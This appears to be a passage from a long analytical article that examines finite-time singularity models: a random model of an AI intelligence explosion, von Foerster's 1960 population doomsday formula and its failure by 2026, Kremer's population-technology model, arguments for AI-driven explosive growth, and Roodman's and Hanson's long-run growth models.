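Nobody knows which row most resembles AI research. Li and colleagues describe the size of an improvement as a free parameter with no direct empirical counterpart, and the modeller chooses what counts as one improvement. The range of 10 to 32 months therefore follows from assuming doubling-sized steps and does not measure how uncertain the date of a real explosion is. Improvements of unequal size would widen the range. For a given mean date and initial rate of improvements, equal sizes give the smallest coefficient of variation. In one family of unequal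 sizes that Li and colleagues solve exactly, the coefficient would be 0.49 instead of 0.37.

### Why the forecast does not sharpen

In the deterministic equation, ε and the current growth rate fix t* exactly. In a Good process with equal-sized improvements, they give only a distribution for the time left, and its relative width never changes.

After each doubling, the process is a copy of the original with every wait shortened by the same factor, so the mean time left and its standard deviation shrink together and their ratio stays at 0.37. The 5% to 95% range always runs from about half the mean to 1.7 times the mean. After five doublings, the mean time left is 4.9 months and the range is 2.5 to 8.3 months. After ten, the mean is 1.3 months and the range is 0.6 to 2.1 months. Infinitely many doublings always remain, and the next few account for most of the uncertainty. If the parameters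 are known, the lengths of past waits do not help predict future ones.

Because exponential waits have no memory, a month without a doubling leaves the expected time left unchanged, so the expected date becomes a month later. Each doubling makes it earlier. For example, the expected date is month 19 at the start and month 21 if no doubling has occurred after two months. If a doubling comes at that point, the expected time left falls to 14.5 months and the expected date becomes month 16.5.

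Li and colleagues use this to calculate how early preparations must begin. If a response takes a year to put in place and must be ready before the explosion with 95% probability, work on it has to begin while the average doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The illustration starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already too late. They suggest that any plan based on the model should depend on the current doubling time instead of a calendar date.

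This result concerns only the effect of chance. A forecaster who did not know ε could learn about it from the arrival of improvements, which could make the forecast more precise. Li and colleagues separately analyse how many improvements an observer must see to tell acceleration from steady growth.

### When the average wait is infinite

Uncertainty about ε can matter much more than randomness in growth. Without randomness, t* = 1/(εg), where g is the initial growth rate, so a value of ε just above zero means a very long wait. In the illustration, g is about 1.85 a year. If all values of ε between 0 and 1 are equally likely, there is a probability of about 5.4% that ε is below 1/18.5 and the wait exceeds ten years. The probability is 0.54% for a wait of more than 100 years and 0.054% for more than 1,000 years.

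Waits ten times longer are ten times less likely, so they add as much to the average. Waits of 10 to 100 years add about 1.25 years, as do waits of 100 to 1,000 years and every tenfold range after that. The average wait is therefore infinite, even though an explosion is certain for every positive ε.

Li and colleagues prove that the same happens in their random model whenever the probability density of ε is continuous and positive at zero. They also illustrate the effect of uncertainty about r with a distribution based on a published 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait in the deterministic equation is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7% chance that it exceeds ten. By comparison, if ε is known to be 0.39 and improvements double A, their formula gives only about a 1-in-7,000 chance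 that luck delays the explosion beyond five years.

The median wait here is under a year and a half, so the infinite average does not mean that a late explosion is likely. The average is a useless summary because extremely long waits with tiny probabilities dominate it. Those waits also require ε to stay constant for centuries. A forecaster who could rule out all values of ε between zero and some small positive number would get a finite average.

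### What the model leaves out

Li and colleagues present all these dates as illustrations, not empirical forecasts. Their model assumes that improvements are independent and always positive and that ε is constant. It leaves out limits on compute and data, and it doesn't account for results that later turn out to be wrong. They cite an example from October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model and three were removed a day later because of a sign error.

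The explosion also depends on improvements continuing to arrive faster as A grows. If physical limits make the rate level off, the average waits stop shrinking, their sum becomes infinite, and the process never explodes. A fixed delay in deploying each improvement also prevents an explosion. Ord points out that a singularity requires infinitely many rounds of compounding in a finite time, and Li and colleagues find no explosion for any value of r in the versions of the model with such a delay.

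## Hyperbolic fits to world population, 1960 to 2026

The best-known blow-up date comes from *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), three members of the electrical engineering staff at the University of Illinois. They fitted a growth equation to about two thousand years of population estimates and concluded that the number of people would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The subtitle made this conditional on population growing as it had in the last two millennia. The date has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive, and decades of later data are available to test the equation.

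### The 1960 formula

Von Foerster and colleagues argued that a population's growth rate could rise with its size if its members communicate. People form coalitions, and a population with strong enough links acts like a single player in a game against nature. Adding people would then raise the growth rate by making the environment less dangerous and improving living conditions. Biologists often assume instead that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, so each fly leaves fewer surviving offspring as the colony grows, and the population levels off.

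They expressed this idea by making the per-capita growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population and k is a constant estimated from data. This is the power law dA/dt = cA^(1+ε) with A = N and ε = 1/k. Its solution is N = K/(t* − t)^k, where K is another constant.

A search of the literature produced 24 estimates of world population that seemed independent of one another. The curve with the smallest squared errors was

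N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the calendar year. The growth exponent ε is therefore about 1.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population, and each doubling takes about half of the time left. The typical deviation from the estimates was about 7%. The figure for 1958, the most recent one, played no part in the calculation.

The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, which was also von Foerster's birthday. The fit was not precise enough to predict the day, because its margin of error on t* was 5.5 years either way.

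Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, using the evidence available in their own times. They added that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond the last observation. That percentage refers to calendar time. The extrapolation in population is unlimited, since the formula gives about five doublings between the year 0 and 1960 and infinitely many in the next 67 years.

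They knew that the equation could fail outside its range. Extended backwards, it implies about 200,000 people a million years ago and a single person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They explained that the assumption of communication loses its meaning in the distant past. But they expected technology, which had kept up with population for over 100 generations, to do so for at least three more, so that people would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. To prevent this, they proposed a control mechanism, the "peoplo-stat", to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or just over two children per family.

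### The dispute in *Science*

Some commentators took the paper as a joke about population fears, although Time called its equations "earnest and scholarly". Mathematicians and demographers wrote to the journal to call the work ridiculous and absurd. The letters from Robertson, Bond and colleagues appeared that March in *Doomsday* (1961), with a reply. The Princeton demographer Ansley Coale published a separate critique in June, which drew a longer reply. Von Foerster and colleagues defended their mathematics and their conclusions.

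The dispute was partly about method. Demographers forecast population from fertility and mortality, usually by age group and region. Von Foerster's side thought this left out people's ability to communicate and thereby enlarge their resources. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists contributions to the argument up to 1990, including his own defence of the formula.

According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), critics objected that the model left out practical limits on how fast a human population can grow. The formula's growth rates support this objection. The yearly rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before the singularity, which gives 1.5% in 1960, 3.7% in 2000, 14% in 2020 and about 50% with two years left. A population could hardly grow faster than 50% a year even if every woman of every age had a baby each year and nobody died. The formula therefore had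 to fail by the end of 2024, and decades earlier under realistic assumptions about fertility.

People used the equation despite the objections. HeadTopics' *Heinz von Foerster 2026 Doomsday Prediction Global Population Growth* (2026), an aggregator's summary, mentions a chemical industry witness who defended pesticides before a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 by citing the coming population explosion. It also mentions a 1971 US Supreme Court abortion case in which the equation served as evidence that the government had no compelling reason to favour population growth.

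### The formula and the record

The table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with the recorded population. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) lists the recorded populations for 1960, 1974 and 1987 as milestones. The other recorded populations are rounded estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Formula as a share of the record |
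|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 93% |
| 1974 | 3.52 | 4.0 | 88% |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5.0 | 93% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.3 | 95% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 | 113% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 341% |

World population stayed above the formula's prediction for more than thirty years. Umpleby titled a 1987 article in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), says that the formula did better than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to lag behind it around 1993.

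The growth rates diverged much earlier. Population grew by an average of 2.1% a year between 1960 and 1974, compared with 1.7% under the formula. It grew by 1.7% a year between 1974 and 1987, compared with 2.2%, and by 1.5% between 1987 and 1999, compared with 3.0%. Unusually fast growth in the 1960s had put the population well above the curve, which took about twenty years to catch up. Population totals therefore still appeared to support the formula in 1990, although its central claim, that the growth rate rises with population, had been false for years.

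The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen puts the peak growth rate in the early 1960s, according to UA.News, while Johansen and Sornette give a maximum of 2.1% in 1970. In either case, the acceleration that the paper extrapolated to 2026 ended within about a decade of publication.

### Why a good fit did not last

The 1960 fit showed that population and its growth rate had risen together over a long period, but not why, or whether the cause would continue. The coalition argument offered one possible cause, but many others would have produced the same curve.

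Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the usual explanation that the population grew because medicine, hygiene and better food production kept more children alive, not because people chose to have more babies. As mortality fell, families had fewer children, especially where contraception and city life spread. Demographers call this change the demographic transition.

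If falling mortality drives the acceleration, the acceleration has a limit, because mortality cannot fall below zero. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that halving the birth rate would stop growth, so there were about twice as many births as deaths in 1960. Eliminating all deaths at that birth rate would only have doubled the growth rate, from the formula's 1.5% to 3%. The formula passes 3% in the early 1990s. Staying on the curve after that would have required a higher birth rate than in 1960, and nothing in the historical data suggested that the rate would rise.

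Instead, the birth rate fell, and it is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, IBTimes UK reports, which is roughly the cut that von Foerster and colleagues had called for. Their forecast was conditional on population continuing to grow as it had before, so strictly speaking it was never tested. But they also theorized that a larger and better connected population grows faster, and from the 1970s onwards growth slowed while the world population became larger and better connected.

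The 1960 formula also fits the accelerating growth of recent centuries better than it fits the past two millennia as a whole. It gives a population of 95 million two thousand years ago, about a third of the roughly 300 million that Johansen and Sornette cite. It is much closer for recent centuries, giving 0.85 billion for 1804 and 1.88 billion for 1927, when the population reached 1 billion and 2 billion.

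### When the date passed

Press reports in the weeks before 13 November 2026 mostly treated the forecast as a curiosity. Origo contrasted it with the United Nations projection that world population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline, and said experts now worry more about a shrinking population. IBTimes UK wrote that few people regard the paper as a literal prediction that humanity will disappear. On the day, UA.News reported Cohen's view that the model matched reality only until demographic trends changed.

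Origo and UA.News both described the 1960 model as exponential, but its main feature is a blow-up date, which an exponential lacks. An exponential would have made a good forecast. At a constant 1.5% a year, the formula's own rate for 1960, the recorded population of 3.0 billion that year would have grown to about 8.1 billion by November 2026. That is close to the actual figure partly by luck, because real growth first rose above 1.5% and later fell below it. Still, the error in the 1960 forecast came almost entirely from assuming that the growth rate would keep rising.

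### Fits that level off

Researchers continued to fit hyperbolas to world population after 1960. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner simplified the formula to 200 billion divided by (2025 − t). His version gives 3.1 billion people for 1960, which is closer to the recorded population than the original formula's figure, and 40 billion for 2020. The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev also regards the difference between an exponent of 0.99 and one of 1 as negligible.

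Others changed the equation so that it no longer reached infinity. The physicist Sergey Kapitza traced hyperbolic growth back 1.6 million years and, as Johansen and Sornette describe, added a saturation effect to limit it. In his model, growth starts to slow around 2005, and the slowdown mirrors the earlier acceleration. Population should therefore level off at about twice its 2005 size, or some 13 billion. In the political scientist Rein Taagepera's 2014 model, population interacts with technology and with the Earth's carrying capacity, the number of people the planet can support, and levels off at about 10 billion.

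Korotayev and two colleagues extended the analysis to 5000 BC, modeling the periods before and after about AD 500 separately. Growth was faster relative to population in the last millennia BC than later. This change is hard to see on an ordinary graph because the increase in recent centuries is so large. A single hyperbola therefore describes even the period before 1960 only roughly.

Models that level off can follow a hyperbola closely for centuries, so no one could have used the data available in 1960 to distinguish them from models with a true singularity. Kapitza and Taagepera had an advantage over von Foerster because they built their models after the slowdown had begun.

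### Oscillations and a date near 2052

Johansen and Sornette kept the singularity but moved its date to 2052 ± 10. They used population and world output (GDP) from the year 0 to 1998, the Dow Jones index extended back to 1790, and five other stock indices. They reported that all of these series gave about the same date, and suggested that feedback between population, capital and technology could explain the agreement.

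Johansen and Sornette fitted a plain power law to population and got a t* of 2078, with ε at about 0.53, half the value from the 1960 fit. The same kind of fit gave 2068 for the Dow Jones. For GDP and the stock indices, they fitted the logarithm rather than the quantity itself, so the implied growth is faster than hyperbolic and resembles the solution of dA/dt = A(log A)². They acknowledged that simple fits could not determine t* well, because many different curves matched the noisy data almost equally closely. For population, they could draw reasonable lines with t* set to 2030, 2040 or 2050.

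To narrow the range, they added log-periodic oscillations, which are waves around the trend, each about 2.8 times shorter than the last as t* approaches. These patterns occur in some physical systems near a singularity, such as materials about to break. Adding the waves cut the typical error of the population fit by a factor of almost four and moved the best-fit date to 2056.

The improvement is limited evidence for the waves, because the formula with waves has seven adjustable parameters, against four without them, and the population series had at most 19 points. The record also contains only three or four waves. Johansen and Sornette noted that the population figures for past centuries come from statistical models, so some of the pattern may reflect how historians filled the gaps. A separate test did support the waves, finding a matching frequency in most versions of the data.

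Removing early points from the series hardly changed the fitted singularity date, but removing recent ones did.

| Last data point | Fitted t* | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

Johansen and Sornette set aside the series ending in 1970 as discrepant and took the spread of the others as their margin of error. The order of the dates, however, suggests that growth was closer to exponential than to the fitted curve. On that curve, the time left would have fallen by 30 years over these three decades, but it stayed at around 60 years. Since the time left is 1/(ε × the current growth rate), a constant value is roughly what exponential growth would produce.

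The Dow Jones fit was no more certain. Johansen and Sornette discarded most of their solutions because the parameters fell outside a plausible range, and the five that remained gave dates of 2053, 2046, 2067, 2009 and 2007. The first two had almost identical errors. Under the preferred solution, the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018 to 2020 and 100,000 in 2026. It first closed above 40,000 in May 2024. Johansen and Sornette had warned that extrapolation would become unreliable closer to the singularity.

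### The change-of-regime defence

Johansen and Sornette knew in 2001 that population growth was already slowing, and they did not expect an infinite population. They argued that a singularity in a fitted curve marks an abrupt transition to a different kind of behaviour. In real systems, friction and finite size smooth out the singularity, as they do when Euler's disk comes to rest. On this view, the slowdown after 1970 showed that humanity had entered the transition. The slowdown began about 80 years before the predicted date, a gap they described as only 4% of the two thousand years studied.

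They also argued that the present era would end irreversibly and that familiar kinds of innovation could not prevent this, because innovation adds to the acceleration. The next regime might be a severe recession, a society that values knowledge over material wealth, or the settlement of other planets, which could start a new acceleration.

This defence is partly sound. Growth cannot follow a singular curve all the way to t*, so anyone who read the 1960 formula as a warning that the trend would break before 2026 was right. But the warning was vague. The trend broke more than half a century before 2026 as families became smaller, which neither the formula nor the coalition argument implied.

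The 4% figure also makes the gap between the slowdown and the date look small. At the peak growth rate of 2.1%, population doubles in about 33 years and would more than quadruple in 80. The curve therefore failed when at least a fourfold predicted increase was still to come.

The defence is also hard to test, because continued acceleration would have confirmed the approach to a singularity, while a slowdown counts as the start of the transition. A more testable version would have to specify how early the slowdown can begin and what should happen around t*. For population, the growth rate peaked about 80 years before 2052, and the United Nations expects the total to peak about 30 years after that year. If that projection is right, 2052 will be an ordinary year of slow growth.

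## Technology as the driver of hyperbolic growth

Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that a larger population grows faster, but explained this only with a loose argument about coalitions. The economist Michael Kremer derived almost the same equation from assumptions about technology in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His derivation also suggests why the acceleration stopped and what might restart it.

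### How people and ideas multiply each other

Kremer took from Thomas Malthus the idea that technology determines how many people the land can support. The population grows when people have more than they need to get by. Because the amount of land is fixed, each extra worker adds less output than the last, so income per person falls until the population stops growing. In the long run, better technology therefore increases the population but not income per person.

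Output is Y = Ap^α, where A is technology, p is population and α is a number between 0 and 1. Income per head is Y/p = Ap^(α−1). If income per head always returns to the same level, p^(1−α) must rise in proportion to A, so p is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Kremer uses α = 2/3 for illustration, which makes p proportional to A³, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

He then assumed that everyone has the same chance of inventing something. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, and one person's use of it does not stop anyone else from using it. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many useful ideas, which everyone can use. If g is research productivity per person, technology grows at the rate gp.

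Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is

(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1−α),

which is proportional to p. This is the power law with a growth exponent ε of 1, and it has a finite-time singularity.

The result can hold even if ideas become harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, technology grows at the rate gp/A. Since A is proportional to p^(1/3), this rate is proportional to p^(2/3). The exponent falls from 1 to 2/3, which delays the singularity but does not remove it.

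### A million years of population

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 estimates of world population and its growth, starting with 125,000 people in one million BC. For each additional billion people, the annual growth rate that followed was about 0.52 percentage points higher. There would have been no such relation if technology improved at a rate independent of population. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as it should if the growth rate is proportional to population, and accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

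Most of that variation comes from the last few centuries, when both numbers were far higher than before. Kremer therefore repeated the test with less weight on short intervals, and again without the data before 200 BC, and got nearly the same slope. When he estimated the exponent instead of assuming it, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on the weights and whether he included the years after 1960.

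The fitted line gives a growth rate of about 2.8% a year for the 1990 population of 5.3 billion. With ε = 1, the time left is one divided by the growth rate, or about 36 years, which again puts t* in 2026. Actual growth in the 1980s was only 1.8% a year. Kremer did not expect the population to become infinite, because his full model includes a reason for growth to slow.

### The regions cut off after the ice age

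World totals cannot show whether population caused technology to improve or the two merely rose together, so Kremer compared regions that were separated at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC. Rising seas from melting ice flooded land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the much smaller Flinders Island. If all of them began with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more inventors, and their technology should have advanced faster.

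By 1500, the technology of five regions separated by sea ranked in order of the regions' size. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with the cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Australia's people were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, the last inhabitants died out roughly 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of this ranking would be 1 in 120.

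He also used the model to predict population densities, choosing g to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People in 1500 (millions) | Recorded density (per km²) | Density in the model (per km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

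The order is better evidence than the numbers. The model puts the density of the Americas at about a sixth of the recorded figure, and it also needs a g about six times the value from the world data. With that g, the Old World's population would have been growing at 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite before 1580. Kremer acknowledged that the calibration required "heroic assumptions".

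Even the order has other possible explanations. A larger landmass has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate as well as more inventors, and five regions are too few to separate the two effects.

Tasmania also shows that technology can go backwards. Archaeologists have found that its people once made bone tools and later lost the skill. Kremer noted that adding such losses to the model creates several steady states and paths to extinction, though he thought they mattered little for the world as a whole.

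### Why the loop broke

In the simple model, population adjusts instantly to the level the land can support, but real populations grow at a limited rate. In Kremer's full model, technology eventually improves too fast for population to keep up, and income per head rises.

World population growth peaked at about 2% a year. With α = 2/3, technology improving at a third of that rate, about 0.7% a year, would have been enough to support the extra people at a constant income. Any faster improvement raised income per person.

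Kremer then assumed that population growth rises with income in poor societies and falls with it in rich ones. Economists have proposed several reasons for the fall, including that parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time raising children, and that parents have fewer children and invest more in each as technology increases the value of education. Worldwide, births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s.

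This account explains more than the 1960 formula does because the same process that accelerates growth eventually ends the acceleration. However, it does not predict when the acceleration will end, and Kremer built the turning point into the model after the slowdown had begun.

Ideas still raise output, but since the demographic transition, extra output no longer leads to more births and therefore more inventors. If new ideas also get harder to find, technology grows steadily only while population does. With one set of Kremer's illustrative numbers, 1% population growth sustains 2% growth in technology. If population stops growing, technological growth gradually fades.

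American history fits this explanation imperfectly. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per head kept growing at an average of about 1.7%. A rising share of people working in research may have offset the slowdown in population growth, but that share can't rise forever.

### How AI could restore it

If AI systems could do the work that people do, companies could again turn output into labour by buying computers. The size of the workforce would no longer depend on how many children people want.

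Suppose output is Y = AK^(1/3)L^(2/3), where A is the level of technology, K is capital (machines and buildings) and L is labour. If the number of workers is fixed, doubling capital raises output by only 26%. But if machines can do everything workers do, investment can double K and L together, which doubles output. Reinvestment then produces exponential growth even without new ideas.

Any steady improvement in technology makes growth faster than exponential. Suppose productivity rises by 10% whenever the stock of machines doubles. Each doubling then takes 1/1.1 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes 11 times as long as the first. If the first takes five years, the singularity at t* is 55 years away.

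Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this argument at length in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times its recent pace. On his account, population, capital and technology all rose with output for most of history, which made growth accelerate. Population stopped rising with output after the demographic transition, but AI could take its place. He considered explosive growth by 2100 plausible if sufficiently capable AI arrives in time.

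In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek distinguished AI that lets capital replicate itself from AI that also lets capital improve itself. As in the two steps of the example above, replication speeds up growth and improvement speeds it up further. They concluded that sufficiently advanced AI would probably have both effects, but they did not assign a probability to a blow-up.

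In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered nine reasons why explosive growth might not happen, including regulation, production bottlenecks, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They thought most of these were unlikely to prevent it, and judged explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour. But they did not think the evidence justified high confidence, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate AI or how much physical inputs would limit production.

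This argument depends heavily on AI being able to replace people in every job. In Kremer's model, each extra person could do any job, including inventing. If AI did only 90% of jobs, a workforce that is no longer growing would have to do the other 10%, and those jobs could slow growth in the rest of the economy. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed tests of whether capital is replacing labour in this way.

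### Roodman's random growth equation

David Roodman, also at Open Philanthropy, looked for the same pattern in world output, the total value of goods and services produced in a year. He described the work in the essay *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) and the technical paper *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He wanted his model to include chance, so that a plague or an early invention could change the later path of growth. He also hoped that a random model would make an infinite economy possible but not inevitable.

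His equation, with ε in place of his letter B, is

dY = (sY^(1+ε) + δY)dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+ε))dW.

Y is world output. The s term is the familiar power law and represents reinvestment in people, capital and ideas. The δ term allows for steady loss, such as forgotten skills, when δ is negative. In the last term, dW is a random shock and σ sets how strong the shocks are. Roodman chose the square root for convenience, because it makes Y^(−ε) follow a well-understood random process. This let him calculate the exact probability of any future level of output.

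Without the shocks, and with δ negative, there is a threshold at which reinvestment just makes up for losses. An economy above the threshold reaches infinity in finite time, while one below it keeps shrinking towards zero but never gets there. With shocks, either outcome can happen from any starting point.

Zero is therefore not an absorbing state that the economy reaches in finite time, but infinity is, at least in the version of the model that Roodman preferred. That version fitted better than another he tried, in which output bounces back from infinity. Since no observation is near infinity, the better fit mainly reflects the strength of the push towards it.

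Roodman estimated world output in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion, in 1990 dollars, by multiplying an estimated 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Like Kremer, he took most of the early population figures from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who acknowledged that they had occasionally guessed. For income from AD 1 onwards, he relied on the economic historian Angus Maddison, and filled the gaps by assuming that income rose with population. He gave the oldest observations about a third as much weight as modern ones.

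### The explosion date

The table shows the median date at which output becomes infinite, given its level in 2019.

| Data | ε | Median explosion date |
|---|---|---|
| Output from 1 million BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Output from 1 million BC, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Output from 10,000 BC, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Population from 10,000 BC, every ten years after 1950 | about 0.5 | 2175 |

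Roodman preferred the third version, whose median has a 95% range of plus or minus 16 years. He distrusted data from before the evolution of language, and thought that yearly figures might mix short-term fluctuations into the long-term trend. The date for population is much later, presumably because fertility fell.

Adding randomness to the model does not remove the paradox of infinite output. Starting from 2019, the preferred fit gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite. This probability is conditional on the equation holding at every level of output, so no one should assign it to the real economy.

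The fit from one million BC fails in a different way, giving the economy of that time only a 2% chance of ever taking off. The estimated threshold for takeoff was about $77 million a year, but output began at $50 million, so the economy was more likely to dwindle. Roodman points out that people can ask about the chance of takeoff only in a world where it happened, but he also thinks the model surely leaves out too much.

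To see which events broke the pattern, he fitted the model to the data before each date and simulated what should have come next. Output was at the 95th percentile of the simulations in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913. The four values since 1990 were all at low percentiles. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the earlier trend implied, and recent growth has been slower than the trend implied.

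Recent growth has fallen well short of the power law. With ε = 0.55 and 28 years left before the singularity, the law implies that output was growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. Output had actually taken 19 years to double, which is about 3.7% a year. The law also implies that output would rise by two-thirds between 2019 and 2026, compared with less than 30% at the pace of the previous two decades.

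The predicted explosion date has also moved later. In one check, Roodman used only data up to 2000 and got a median date of 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved the median to 2047, so the time left fell only from 31 years to 28. As with Johansen and Sornette's population fits, this suggests that growth was closer to exponential than to the fitted curve.

Roodman replies that the slowdown could be a pause. Earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and he argues that economists have no good theory of why growth should be steady. Growth is steady in standard models because the modeller assumes that labour and technology grow at constant rates. Without that assumption, growth accelerates easily. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles all four inputs, output rises to four,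 because the doubled technology makes the doubled labour, capital and skills twice as productive. Investing at the same rate then adds four more units to each input, bringing each to six, and output rises to 36.

He does not expect output to become infinite, since real innovations take time to spread. He reads the fit as a sign that the economy is unstable and could either surge, most plausibly through AI, or collapse. In one simulation, he added natural resources that renew slowly and are used up by production. The explosion began about a thousand years earlier with these resources, but they ran out as it started, and output fell to zero. Until then, the simulated history looked much like the one in which output explodes.

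### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (2000) described the same long history as a few periods, or modes, of steady exponential growth in output, each with its own rate. The faster modes start out too small to notice and eventually overtake the slower ones.

| Mode | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

These figures are estimates from a fit in which the modes blend into one another. World output has never kept doubling every 6.3 years, and the doubling that ended in 2019 took three times as long.

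The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a new mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that such a mode would begin within the next century. The evidence is weak because it consists of only two transitions.

A sum of three exponentials has no singularity, since it never grows faster than its fastest term, but Roodman notes that an endless series of modes would produce a singularity. Hanson found that output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, or about eight doublings. At the doubling times above, eight doublings take about 7,000 years for farming, 50 years for industry and four months or less for the next mode. If modes keep shortening like this, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.

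AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* notes that if history is a series of growth modes, growth may stay slower than the smooth curve implies for a while and then jump to a much faster mode. Steady growth since 1950 therefore counts against Roodman's curve, but it is what we would expect between transitions under Hanson's model.

### The dispute over the early data

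In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an informal study of growth before the modern era, Ben Garfinkel argued that the early figures are too unreliable to show steady acceleration. He rejected the hypothesis that growth was proportional to the size of the economy, and argued that a few abrupt changes, above all the industrial revolution, could explain the record as well as a smooth curve could.

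Kremer's own figures show the difficulty. The averages below are calculated from his population table.

| Period | Population (millions) | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 4000 BC | 4 to 7 | 0.009% |
| 4000 BC to AD 1 | 7 to 170 | 0.080% |
| AD 1 to 1700 | 170 to 610 | 0.075% |
| 1700 to 1900 | 610 to 1,625 | 0.49% |
| 1900 to 1990 | 1,625 to 5,333 | 1.3% |

For 5,700 years, the average growth rate stayed roughly the same while population rose almost ninetyfold. If the growth rate were proportional to population, it would have been about nine times as high in the third period as in the second. Even with Roodman's exponent of 0.55, it would have more than tripled. The data in the table look more like a jump when farming spread, a long plateau, and another jump after 1700.

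Kremer had anticipated the objection that the trend appears only after the industrial revolution. He pointed out that population growth averaged 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.073% from then until 1600. But the first period combines 6,000 years of very slow growth with 4,000 years of much faster growth, and the increase disappears if the period starts in 4000 BC. The resulting long plateau in the growth rate is itself uncertain, because plagues and wars held down growth after AD 1 and because the earlier numbers are partly guesswork.

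Population figures from before 10,000 BC are less reliable. Hanson complained that the standard estimates, by the ecologist Edward Deevey, cited no sources and had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. He used other estimates instead, including one of half a million people for the period between one million and 500,000 BC. Roodman found that multiplying the area and population density behind that estimate gives almost ten million people.

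Kremer and Roodman both defended their results against errors in the data. Kremer noted that random errors would tend to hide the relationship he found, in which larger populations grow faster. If the population estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so a small population appears to grow quickly. Roodman raised and then lowered all the early figures according to their uncertainty, and the median explosion date stayed between 2043 and 2050. However, he changed the figures smoothly over time, so his test does not show whether growth rose gradually or in steps.

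Roodman also replies that any exponent above zero produces a singularity. This is true of the equation, but fitting a smooth curve to data that rise in steps can also yield such an exponent. *A note on historical economic growth* defends the idea of a feedback loop between ideas, output and people, and calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

The record rules out a single exponential over the past 12,000 years, but it is not enough to distinguish a noisy hyperbola from a few steps, since there are only two large steps and the figures around the first are the least reliable. A good overall fit doesn't settle the question either. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of Roodman's simulated histories, but those histories vary enormously. In one, the economy explodes before 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't by AD 5000.

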